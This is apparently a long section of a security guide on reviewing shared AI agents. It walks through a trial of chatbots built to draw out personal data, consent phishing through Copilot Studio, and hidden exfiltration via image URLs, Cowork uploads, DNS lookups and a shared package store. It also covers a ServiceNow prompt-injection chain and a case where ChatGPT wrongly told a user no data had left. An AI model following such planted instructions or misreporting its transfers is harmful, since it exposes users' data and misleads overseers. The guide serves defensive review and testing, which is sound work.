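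Many builders seem to have treated the policy link as a formality. Carrillo and colleagues found 388 links to Google's website and 142 to the Canadian government's. Yan and colleagues could open 92 of the 109 policy links they found, and one of the broken links was a placeholder the builder had never replaced.

None of this shows that the recipients misused the data, and much of it looks like carelessness. Wu and colleagues found that 1.9% of GPTs with actions still contained a sample action from OpenAI's builder page, probably by accident. But the results do show that a privacy policy is a poor substitute for reading the fields, because a careless builder may link to the wrong policy and a hostile one can write a policy that looks perfect.

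### Agents that draw information out of people

An action can only send what the conversation contains. A builder who wants more can have the agent ask the user for it, a technique security researchers call elicitation. This requires only a few lines in the embedded instructions and no technical skill. The builder of a custom GPT can then add an action with a broad field to receive the answers.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial with 502 people to test how chatbots can elicit personal information. They built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three open models, two small and one larger. Each participant chatted with one chatbot about whatever they liked, then answered questions about the experience. The participants knew they were in a study but learned its real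 purpose only afterwards.

| Chatbot | What it did | Personal data it obtained | How participants responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Chatted normally | Very little | Low perceived risk, few false answers |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal details throughout | The most, about equal to the user-benefit chatbot | High perceived risk, less trust, more false answers |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked for details | The most, about equal to the direct chatbot | Much the same as for the direct chatbot |
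| Reciprocal | Also offered empathy, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, but far more than the benign one | Trusted as much as the benign chatbot, with equally few false answers |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most items, but the reciprocal one would probably be more useful to a data thief, because people gave it truthful answers and didn't notice much wrong. The researchers checked some answers against details participants had already given the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people had lied. Of these, 33 had used the direct or user-benefit chatbot, four the reciprocal one and three the benign one.

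Participants' comments help explain the difference. One person who used a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal details about as often, but their questions followed more naturally from what the person had just said. A few people found these chatbots' human-sounding stories fake or unnecessary.

People were also much more likely to disclose personal details in conversation than on a form. The researchers separately offered people a more personalised chatbot if they first filled in some personal details. Only 24% gave any, whereas more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something.

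The trial is good evidence that friendliness makes people more open and less suspicious. It is weaker evidence about the most damaging kinds of data, because participants mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. They may also have been more relaxed than usual because a university was running the study, although many lied about details that the recruitment site already had.

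The models are old too. The larger one obtained more data than the two small ones, and one of the small ones often stopped asking for personal information after the first few exchanges. Current models are better at following instructions through a long conversation, so they could probably keep asking for longer. They may also refuse more often. The models in the trial declined a plain request to collect personal information until the researchers reworded the instructions.

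A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent isn't collecting personal information. People showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbots, so user feedback might well expose agents like these, but it would probably miss a reciprocal one. A reviewer who can read the embedded instructions should look for any that tell the agent to find out about the user. A reviewer who can't read them can chat with the agent using invented details and note each question that the task doesn't require.

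### Sign-in requests and consent phishing

Signing in can give away much more than answering a question. With OAuth, a user connecting an app to their Microsoft account sees a Microsoft page listing the permissions the app requests, such as reading email. If the user accepts, Microsoft issues a token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use those permissions. The app never receives the user's password.

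In consent phishing, an attacker registers an app and tricks someone into granting it permissions. The usual advice about checking the web address and using two-factor authentication doesn't help much, because the user really is signing in to Microsoft. The attacker gets a token that can be used to read the person's email or do whatever else the permissions allow.

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed how a shared agent can make this more convincing. The target receives a link to a Copilot Studio agent on a genuine Microsoft domain. The page resembles Microsoft's other Copilot pages and has a login button, but the agent's builder controls where the button leads. In the demonstration, it led to a consent request for the attacker's app.

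After the target accepted, the agent received the token through the normal sign-in process and forwarded it to the attacker's server. The target could then chat with the agent normally. Microsoft's servers sent the token to the attacker's, so the transfer didn't appear in the target's web traffic.

The target of this attack sees a request that lists the permissions accurately but is misleading about the recipient. A Microsoft address shows that Microsoft hosts the page, but an outsider may have built the agent on it and may receive the token.

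When Datadog published its report on 20 October 2025, two groups were still exposed. Ordinary staff were exposed only if the attacker already controlled an account in their organisation and could register an app there. An attacker outside the organisation could also target administrators who manage applications, because these administrators can approve almost any permission for any app.

Microsoft acknowledged the technique, called it social engineering and said product updates would address it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. Microsoft has also been tightening its default consent policy, which sets the permissions staff can grant an app without an administrator.

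| When the change took effect | What staff can no longer allow an app to do by themselves |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | Read or change all the files and SharePoint sites they can access |
| Late October to November 2025 | Read their mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings, or make most kinds of change to them |
| June to July 2026 | Read or change tasks and shared contacts, change their own contacts, or see the list of people they deal with |

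The November change was the largest. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced it on 2 October, 18 days before Datadog's report, so the change was not a response to CoPhish. Microsoft (2026) announced the latest change in May.

The policy now blocks many of the permissions a token thief would want, but not all of them. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* lists all 36 blocked permissions. Neither that list nor the one in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* includes sending email as the user or reading and editing OneNote notes. Datadog's demonstration obtained both permissions from an ordinary employee. Staff can probably still grant them unless another setting prevents it, and an attacker who can send email from a real employee's account can more easily deceive that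 person's colleagues.

The default policy also leaves older approvals in place. If someone allowed an app to read their mail in 2024, the app can keep reading it until somebody revokes its access. Organisations that wrote their own consent policy don't receive Microsoft's changes, so they should compare their policy with the current default. The default policy doesn't reduce the wider powers of administrators who manage applications.

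Microsoft makes an exception for popular mail apps such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, which staff can still connect to their mailboxes. The exception depends on each app's identification number, so an attacker can't qualify just by copying a name. Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026) recorded a change to those numbers in August, so administrators who copied the old numbers into their own policies should check them.

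Another safeguard is on by default. If Microsoft judges a user's consent request to be risky, an administrator has to approve it instead, according to Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings*. This helps only if the administrator examines the request properly.

Datadog recommends a stricter consent policy than Microsoft's default and advises organisations to stop ordinary staff from registering new apps, which the default settings allow. It also recommends warning administrators that the consent policy won't stop them from approving a dangerous request. It would be sensible for administrators to try unfamiliar agents from an ordinary account, where approving the wrong request would do less damage.

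### Three questions for each request

A reviewer can ask whether each field in an action, question in a conversation or permission on a consent page is needed, who receives it, and what the recipient could do with it.

If the agent could do its job without an item, the builder should remove the request for it. If it couldn't, something narrower may be enough, such as a city instead of a full address. Optional fields need the same check, because the agent can still send out what users enter in them. Three of the eight GPTs that Wei and colleagues confirmed had an optional field for an email address, and they sent the address on whenever a user supplied one.

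Finding the recipient can take more work. The menu of a custom GPT with actions has a "Privacy settings" button, which Yan and colleagues used to find the domain of each outside service. That domain may belong to a go-between such as Zapier, which can pass data to many other services, so the reviewer may have to ask the builder where the data ends up. For a sign-in request, the app and its publisher matter more than the address of the page that led to it.

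The last question is what the recipient could do with what it receives, whatever the builder says it will do. That depends partly on what else the recipient has. Wu and colleagues found one advertising service, AdIntelli, in 3.5% of GPTs with actions. It received the subject of the conversation along with the GPT's name and description, and because it was in so many GPTs, it could follow people from one to another. Unlike a piece of data, a token gives continuing access, including to emails that haven't arrived yet.

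Suppose a company wants to share an agent that books dental appointments for its staff. The builder has requested five things:

| Request | Is it needed? | Who receives it? | What could they do with it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred times | Yes | The booking service | Very little |
| Phone number | Yes, if the dentist confirms by phone | The booking service and the dentist | Call the user or match the number with other records |
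| The user's full message | No, a short field for the type of appointment is enough | The booking service | Read anything the user mentioned, including other health problems |
| Email address for product updates | No | The builder | Send advertising or phishing emails |
| Permission to read and change the user's calendar | No, the user can type in the times | Whoever holds the token | See and alter appointments until someone revokes access |

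The reviewer could ask the builder to remove the email field and the calendar permission, and to replace the full message with a choice between a check-up, a cleaning and an urgent visit. The agent could still book the appointment.

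## Finding ways data can leave without the user being told

Security researchers have shown more than once that a GPT with no actions and no connected apps could still send data out through features meant for other purposes, such as showing pictures or running code. Such a GPT appears, from its settings, to have no way of doing this. An outbound channel is any technical path from a conversation to an outsider, and a hidden one gives the user no warning before the data leaves.

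Four well-documented cases date from 2023 to 2026. The researchers did not report any real victims, and vendors have since closed or narrowed most of the channels. The cases are still useful because each involves a kind of component that a reviewer might not think to test.

### A remote image, 2023

ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. When an answer contained the Markdown for a picture, the user's browser requested the picture from whatever web address the model had written. An address can include extra text after the page's name, and the server receives all of it. If the model put the user's last message into the address, the browser sent that message to the server's owner when it requested the picture, which could be a single invisible pixel.

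Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this to OpenAI in April 2023. Roman Samoilenko found the same weakness independently that spring, according to SecurityWeek, and OpenAI replied that this was a feature and that it did not plan to address it. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May.

GPTs made the weakness easier to exploit. Previously, an attacker had to get malicious text in front of someone's chatbot, for instance on a web page the person asked it to summarise. The builder of a GPT could put the instruction in the GPT itself. *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this with a GPT called The Thief, which offered to play tic-tac-toe. Before the game, it asked for an email address to personalise the experience and a password as a security step. It then sent whatever the user typed to an outside server through a hidden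 image.

The user could see the request for a password, which should have looked odd in a game of tic-tac-toe, but nothing on the screen showed that the answers had left ChatGPT. Because the GPT needed no action, ChatGPT didn't ask the user for approval, and a reviewer would have found no outside service in the settings.

Rehberger reported The Thief on 13 November 2023. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages. Rehberger published the demonstration on 12 December, and OpenAI began to restrict images within days.

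The first fix was partial. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how the web version of ChatGPT began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before loading it. The iPhone app made no such check, so the original attack still worked there. Small amounts of data still got through on the web. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and nine passed the check.

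The check also trusted some domains too broadly. One belonged to a cloud storage service where any customer can read a log of the requests sent to their account. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger used this to extract a summary of a user's recent conversations. He had told OpenAI about the gap in October 2024 and was still waiting for news of a fix when the post came out in 2025. The security firm Tenable reported a similar way around the check in December 2024, and its advisory listed no fix.

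Around August 2025, OpenAI tightened its rules to stop ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses it had found. *ZombieAgent*, from Radware, another security firm, showed that an attacker could still get data out by preparing many fixed addresses in advance, so that the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so an employer watching its own network would not have seen them. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

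OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the resulting rule. ChatGPT may load a web address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that collects public web addresses much as a search engine does. It has no access to anyone's conversations, so it almost certainly won't have recorded an address containing a user's blood test result. If the crawler hasn't recorded an address, the agent has to look for another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

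OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and found two problems with it. Many respectable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Rehberger's cloud storage example suggests a third problem, since the owner of a trusted domain can rent space on it to anyone.

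The new rule is a big improvement, but it doesn't stop every leak. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that someone with a large website already has many pages on the crawler's list, and which of them the agent opens can still carry information. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. If each page stood for one character, a 1,200-character text would take 1,200 page loads, which is slow and conspicuous, but a six-digit code would take only six. Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. The rule protects only the features that use it, and Rehberger warns that developers at OpenAI may not apply it everywhere.

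A check on what ChatGPT fetches may not cover software outside ChatGPT at all. Slack and Telegram can show a preview of a link by fetching the page as soon as the message arrives. The security firm PromptArmor found that if an agent has been misled into putting user data in the link, its message can therefore leak that data without anyone clicking. This matters for workspace agents because they post in Slack.

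### A permitted destination, January 2026

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. It can work on files in a folder on the user's computer, and it runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one. By default, the virtual machine can contact only a short list of internet domains. Willison explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) that this list included Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude.

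Anthropic's API can also store files, and it puts them in the account whose key is sent with the upload. The network filter checked that the data was going to Anthropic, but not which account would receive it.

PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. In the demonstration, a user who has connected a folder of confidential property documents uploads a file that looks like a skill for analysing real estate, of the kind people share on forums. The file is a Word document with hidden text that includes the attacker's API key. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, the model follows the hidden text and uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account.

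That file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The user could have seen the upload by expanding a collapsed line showing that a command was running, but would have had to understand the command to notice anything wrong. The attacker could then open their own account and ask Claude questions about the loan.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, to upload customer records. In that separate test, the hidden text was in a guide for connecting a new AI tool. Both models are now old, but a stronger model only makes this attack less likely to succeed, because data could still be sent to the open destination.

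Anthropic already knew about the weakness. Rehberger had found it in Claude before Cowork existed, and Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" it. Anthropic had advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious actions, but PromptArmor objected that ordinary office workers can't be expected to recognise prompt injection. That objection seems fair, since the only sign here was a line of code.

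TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine after the demonstration. It is unclear whether those updates closed this route, and PromptArmor's report has no later note of a fix. An organisation that uses Cowork with confidential files should ask Anthropic or test the route itself, and until then assume it is open.

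Restricting the virtual machine's uploads to the user's own account would make an attacker's key useless without blocking Anthropic's API altogether. The question of whose account receives the data also arises for every other service on a company's permitted list. File-sharing sites and code repositories let anyone open an account, so an agent that is allowed to contact one of them can usually send data to any of its customers.

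Data can also leak through messages to permitted recipients. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Microsoft's comparable agent, again through a poisoned skill. The attack exploited Copilot Cowork's automatic approval of some emails and Teams messages, and it often succeeded even with Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model.

### Name lookups, March 2026

ChatGPT runs code in a container, a temporary computing environment separated from the rest of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI designed the container to have no internet access, and ordinary attempts to contact an outside server failed. But code running there could still look up domain names.

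The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. When a computer looks up a name, other servers pass the query along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The owner of example.com can therefore see that someone looked up recipes.example.com, even if no such site exists. If the name contains data, the owner can receive that data without any connection to a website. Replies travel back along the same path, so the owner can also send data back.

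Attackers have long used this trick to get data out of company networks. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026), by researchers at the security company Check Point, showed that it also worked from ChatGPT's container. The researchers first put the instruction in a prompt that a user might copy from a website, perhaps one that promised to unlock paid features. Once the user sent that prompt, every later message in the conversation could leak.

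They then built the instruction into a GPT that acted as a personal doctor, so the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to paste anything. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, while the attacker's server received both the assessment and the patient's name.

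The user in the demonstration saw no warning or approval request. By contrast, when a GPT calls an action, ChatGPT can show a dialog with the destination and the data. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer to resist or mention. The denial fits this explanation, although a hostile builder could also write an agent that denies sending data. Asking an agent where the data went is a poor test because the model can describe what it has been told about its environment but cannot observe the network independently.

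Check Point's researchers also used the channel to run commands in the container from outside, and the results went straight back to them without appearing in the chat. The model's safety training did not apply to those commands because the model never handled them.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its report. This route was therefore not yet fully closed in January, when OpenAI explained its new rule for web addresses. The rule governed which pages ChatGPT could load, but the lookups came from code in the container. Until the fix, a hostile builder could receive the most sensitive parts of a conversation, despite OpenAI's promise that builders cannot view them.

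### Why a summary is enough

The model had already picked out the valuable part of the PDF, so Check Point's researchers did not need to steal the whole file. A slow channel is much more useful to a thief when there is less data to send.

A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, and the attacker's own domain and the encoding use up some of them, so suppose each lookup carries roughly 150 characters of stolen text. A summary of 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, takes 1,200 ÷ 150 = 8 lookups. A 10-megabyte file, counting one character per byte, takes 10,000,000 ÷ 150, or about 67,000 lookups.

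| What leaves | Characters | Lookups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient's name and a one-line assessment | 150 | 1 |
| A 200-word summary | 1,200 | 8 |
| A 20-page contract as plain text | 60,000 | 400 |
| A 10-megabyte file | 10,000,000 | about 67,000 |

An alarm set at 1,000 lookups per conversation would catch the theft of the file but miss everything else in the table. Lowering it to eight would catch the summary but would probably also set off the alarm during a lot of harmless work, because software looks up names whenever it downloads something.

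The total amount of data stays small even for a popular agent. If an agent has 1,500 conversations a week and leaks a 200-word summary of each, it sends out 1.8 million characters, less than a fifth of that one file. But it would also make 12,000 lookups, and if they all went to one unfamiliar domain, anyone who added them up across users would notice them. For ChatGPT's container, only OpenAI could have done that, because customers could not see the lookups.

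Checking the agent's answers doesn't help much either. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically fetched previews of web links, in a setup that ran entirely on the researchers' own machines. Hidden instructions on a page made the agent send data out in about 89% of attempts, while the user got a harmless-looking answer. Checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Watching the network traffic produced no false alarms in the runs without an attack, so it was a much better signal, at least in that controlled setup.

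The researchers also split the data across several requests, so that a filter checking one request at a time would get only a fragment. Splitting made the attack less reliable and cut one measure of successful leakage by 73%. But a short summary needs little splitting, which is another reason to worry more about the summary than about the file.

### A store shared between accounts, September 2026

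Check Point described another hidden channel on 8 September 2026, as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reported. It carried data from one ChatGPT account to another, so the data didn't have to go to an outside server.

ChatGPT's containers had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let them fetch the extra software packages that code often needs from an internal store, which ran on JFrog Artifactory. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they all used this store. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026), the containers' credentials also let them attach text to items in the store and read what other containers had attached.

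These pieces of text were metadata meant for describing packages. Check Point's researchers wrote some from one account and read them moments later from another, splitting anything too long for a single entry. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they compared the result to a shared clipboard.

To use the clipboard against someone, an attacker first had to get an instruction into that person's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim pastes in a prompt, opens and continues a shared conversation, or uses a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. The instruction made ChatGPT check the clipboard for a task, carry it out with whatever access the victim had given ChatGPT, and leave the result there for the attacker to collect.

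In the demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail and sent an ordinary message unrelated to email. ChatGPT answered it normally, but in the same turn it also retrieved email data from the victim's account and passed it to the attacker's session. Uploaded files and other connected services, such as Google Drive or Microsoft Teams, could have been exposed in the same way.

The victim got one clue, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail". It appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to refuse, and it didn't show that the contents had gone to someone else. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. The setting might have revealed the unexpected use of Gmail, but the user would still have been approving access to their own mailbox, with no mention of a second account.

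Check Point called the pattern a "coerced insider" because the model uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has manipulated it. The worst part for anyone reviewing a GPT is that its configuration did not have to contain the task, only the instruction to check the store for it. The attacker could change the task there at any time without editing the GPT, so the GPT's version history would not have shown the change.

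OpenAI shut down the store that the researchers had used, and the channel no longer worked by the time they published. The published accounts do not give an exact date. Check Point warned that other AI platforms may have similar stores. OpenAI closed both of Check Point's channels before the public heard of them, which was much better than its response in 2023, when it dismissed the report about The Thief.

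ChatGPT had an earlier, smaller version of the same problem. Embrace The Red reported that it gave each user a single container for all the GPTs they used, so one GPT could read or overwrite files uploaded while using another. The files stayed within that user's container, but the GPTs could have different builders, so a malicious builder's GPT could have read files the user had given to another builder's GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

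### Why the safeguards missed the transfers

Each of the four channels used a component that its designers treated as closed or trusted but that could still carry data. Any safeguard that existed controlled only something close to the leak.

| Component | What the vendor controlled | What could still carry data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images in ChatGPT's answers | Calls to outside services through actions | The web address of a picture |
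| Cowork's permitted domains | Which company's server received data | The choice of account on that server |
| ChatGPT's code container | Connections to outside servers | The names in DNS lookups |
| ChatGPT's package store | Direct contact between containers | Text attached to shared items |

An approval step can work only if the software detects that it is about to send data. ChatGPT could show an approval request before a GPT called an action because an action call is a distinct event with a known destination. The software did not treat loading a picture, looking up a name or labelling a package as sending data, so it showed no request for these, and adding more requests of the same kind would not have helped.

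The model was less at fault in the DNS case, where its environment was supposed to be sealed, than in the Cowork case, where the command was openly an upload that used a key from a stranger's document. A model that resisted prompt injection better could have refused that command. Better models should therefore prevent some of these leaks, but they help less against a hostile builder, whose instructions the model is meant to follow.

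A component that cannot carry the data out at all is safer, which is the reason to block outbound traffic by default. But the designers of the code container tried this and missed DNS, one of the best-known ways around a network block. Text attached to software packages was much harder to foresee. Known channels are therefore worth testing, even though a clean result cannot prove that no others exist.

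### Components to test

A tester needs a unique invented phrase, a web server whose logs they can read, a domain whose DNS lookups they can record, and a second account. They put the phrase into a conversation and check whether it appears in the logs or the second account, regardless of what the agent says. On a vendor's platform, the tester must follow the vendor's rules for security research and may have to ask the vendor about parts that customers cannot reach.

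- Images and other embedded content: can an answer make the app load something from any website, with text from the conversation in the address?
- Links the agent opens: does the check cover the exact address, and does it still apply when a page forwards the agent elsewhere?
- Link previews: does Slack, Teams or any other app where the agent posts fetch a link before anyone clicks it?
- Code tools: can code that the agent runs contact an outside server?
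- Name lookups: do they still work from the code environment when ordinary connections fail?
- Permitted domains: can an outsider open an account on any of these services and receive an upload there?
- Emails and messages: which ones can the agent send without approval, and who can receive them?
- Package stores, caches and other internal services: can one account read anything that another account has written?
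- Working files: can a different agent used by the same person open or change them?
- Web, desktop and mobile apps: do they all give the same results? OpenAI's first image check protected only people using ChatGPT on the web.

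## Choosing whose account the agent acts through

An agent has to sign in to a service before it can read files or send messages there, and the account it uses limits what it can reach. OpenAI lets builders of workspace agents choose between two kinds of account for each connected app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, so the agent can open only what that person could already open. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared login for everyone, so users don't have to sign in during a run.

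That shared login may be the builder's own. The agent will then answer a colleague's questions about a document the builder can open, even if the colleague can't. An ordinary question to an agent that is working normally can therefore expose the document, without an attacker or a hidden instruction.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than the person directing it and uses that authority for them without checking whether they are entitled to it. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) has permission to update its owner's billing records. A user who isn't allowed to change those records tells the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrites it.

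A shared agent is harder to protect than a compiler because people can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language. The builder can't list in advance every question whose answer depends on a private file.

### OpenAI's settings for workspace agents

Builders can choose between the two kinds of account only when people use the agent in ChatGPT. In Slack, all of a workspace agent's app connections must be shared because, according to OpenAI, Slack can't pause a run to have each person sign in. A builder whose agent uses end-user accounts in ChatGPT has to switch them to shared ones before adding the agent to a Slack channel. Even if the instructions and files stay the same, people in the channel may then be able to get things from the agent that they couldn't get before.

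OpenAI warns on its help page that if builders publish an agent that uses their own logins, anyone who can use it may be able to see data or take actions "as the creator". It advises builders to use a service account (one that belongs to the agent, not a person) where possible, and to give it only the access the job requires. Builders who connect their own account anyway should keep the agent to a trusted channel of company employees and limit what the connection can do. Administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with agent-owned connections.

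The people who can use an agent-owned account may also change without its owner noticing. If the owner shares the agent with a workspace group, anyone who later joins the group automatically gets access to it. While an agent is live in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps, but editors can still rewrite its instructions and publish the new version. They can therefore change what the agent does with an account that isn't theirs.

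On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released an assistant for Enterprise customers that mixes the two approaches. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that @ChatGPT runs on a service account and uses company connections that an administrator sets up. If a request needs someone's own email or files, the assistant can ask that person for permission to use their connected apps. Their approval doesn't let anyone else use those apps.

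An assistant in Slack can use people's own accounts, and the rule about shared connections comes from how OpenAI built workspace agents. @ChatGPT also doesn't respond to Slack guests or work in channels shared with another organisation, which excludes some of the riskiest audiences.

### Copilot Studio and Notion

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, tools that connect to other services use the end user's account by default, which is the safer setting. Builders can switch a tool to author authentication, so that it runs on their own credentials, but Microsoft warns them before they publish. The choice matters most when a builder shares an agent with a whole organisation. Microsoft (2026) lists sharing this widely as a common misconfiguration.

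Administrators can remove the option for an entire environment, which is a container for a group of agents. Microsoft says that every existing agent in the environment then immediately starts asking users to sign in for themselves. The restriction also covers Power Automate flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can start.

Banning builders' credentials means that agents can't run on a schedule or in the background, because nobody is there to sign in. A company that wants both safe chat agents and a nightly report could put them in separate environments and apply the ban only to the chat agents, but someone would then have to review the other agents more closely.

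Microsoft has also been working on a narrower control, which stops people from sharing agents that rely on their builders' credentials. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gave 24 July 2026 as the start date for the control's public preview. Restricting sharing seems sensible, because an agent that uses its builder's credentials can do much less harm when only the builder uses it.

Notion, a workplace app for documents and databases, makes the opposite choice. Its custom agents never take on the permissions of the person asking. The builder gives each agent access to particular pages and apps, and the agent uses that access to answer anyone allowed to use it. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* gives the example of BudgetBot, which a finance team connects to its private pages. Department heads who can't open those pages can ask BudgetBot about them and receive anything from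 a short summary to the full text.

Notion describes this as "by design", and there is a good reason for it. The department heads need answers about their budgets, and the finance team doesn't want to give them every page. But the same design has some surprising effects, which Notion's help pages mostly spell out:

- Removing someone from a private page doesn't stop them from getting its contents through an agent they can still use.
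- If a database hides some rows from a user, the agent may reveal them.
- If the agent can edit a page, its users can have it make changes there, even without access of their own.
- Anyone with editing rights over the agent can read all the chats that users have had with it.

A builder also needs only view access to a page to give an agent view access to it. So a person who can read a page but not share it can apparently open it to others by sharing an agent. They could always have copied the text, but an agent also picks up later changes.

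In Notion, the agent appears by name in the share menu of every page it can open, and the page's owner can remove it there even without access to the agent itself. But if a workspace agent used its builder's Google account, the sharing list on a Drive folder would presumably show only the builder. The folder's owner couldn't tell from the list that everyone in a Slack channel could now ask the agent about the folder's contents.

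The list of people with access to a Notion agent may also leave out some who can trigger it. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* warns that if an agent responds to messages in a Slack channel, people without access to the agent may still trigger it, and everyone in the channel can see what it posts.

### A pay folder and a channel of 40 people

Suppose a personnel manager builds an agent to answer questions about leave, expenses and benefits. The manager's Google account has access to the staff handbook and a folder of everyone's salaries. The agent serves a Slack channel with 40 members, but only three of them, including the manager, are allowed to read the salary folder.

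The table shows who could access the folder through the agent. It assumes that the agent follows any reasonable request and that nobody has added further limits.

| Account and place | Who can have the agent open the folder | Who can read the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-user accounts, private chats in ChatGPT | The 3 | The person who asked |
| End-user accounts, answers posted in the channel | The 3 | All 40 |
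| The manager's account, private chats in ChatGPT | All 40 | The person who asked |
| The manager's account, answers posted in the channel | All 40 | All 40 |
| A service account that can open only the handbook | Nobody | Nobody |

A workspace agent in Slack can't use end-user accounts, so the manager has to use a shared login. If that login is the manager's own account, 37 people gain access to the salaries, even without asking for them directly. For example, someone might ask whether the company can afford a better pension scheme, and the agent might look in the pay folder for relevant figures.

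The manager could add an instruction never to discuss pay. This would probably work most of the time, but the model would still have access to the folder and would have to recognise every question that touches on pay. Google's record of who opened the folder would be little help afterwards, because it would probably attribute every request to the manager.

The service account solves this more reliably. If the account can't open the folder, the agent can't reveal the salaries, however the question is worded. The three people with permission have to open the folder themselves, but the agent can still answer questions about leave and expenses.

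A service account helps here only because its access is narrower. If the manager also gave it access to the pay folder, all 40 people could get the salaries as before. Anthropic uses service accounts for Claude Tag, its assistant for Slack, and says this makes the agent's behaviour predictable, because what it can do never depends on who asked. That helps administrators, but it also gives the most junior person in the channel the same access through the agent as the most senior. Anthropic adds that, by default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can call Claude in a channel, even without a Claude account.

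### Planted text in someone else's session

When an agent acts through each end user's account, people can't use it to get the builder's access. But an outsider who can get text into what the agent reads can still exploit the access of whoever is using it.

Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle support tickets. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings in November. ServiceNow's agents, called Now Assist, normally run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, much like a workspace agent with an end-user account.

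According to AppOmni, Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted and summarised tickets, while the other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The test then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket with instructions for AI agents in its description.
2. The administrator had the sorting agent process the ticket.
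3. The sorting agent followed the planted instructions and brought in the more powerful agent to do what it couldn't do itself.
4. The agents read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and he could also send data out by email.

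The sorting agent could pass work to another agent because of ServiceNow's defaults. ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a company publishes to the same channel into a team, and each can discover the others. Most administrators probably don't realise that they have connected a harmless agent to a powerful one. Notion's custom agents can also pass work to other agents, but only to those the builder has added.

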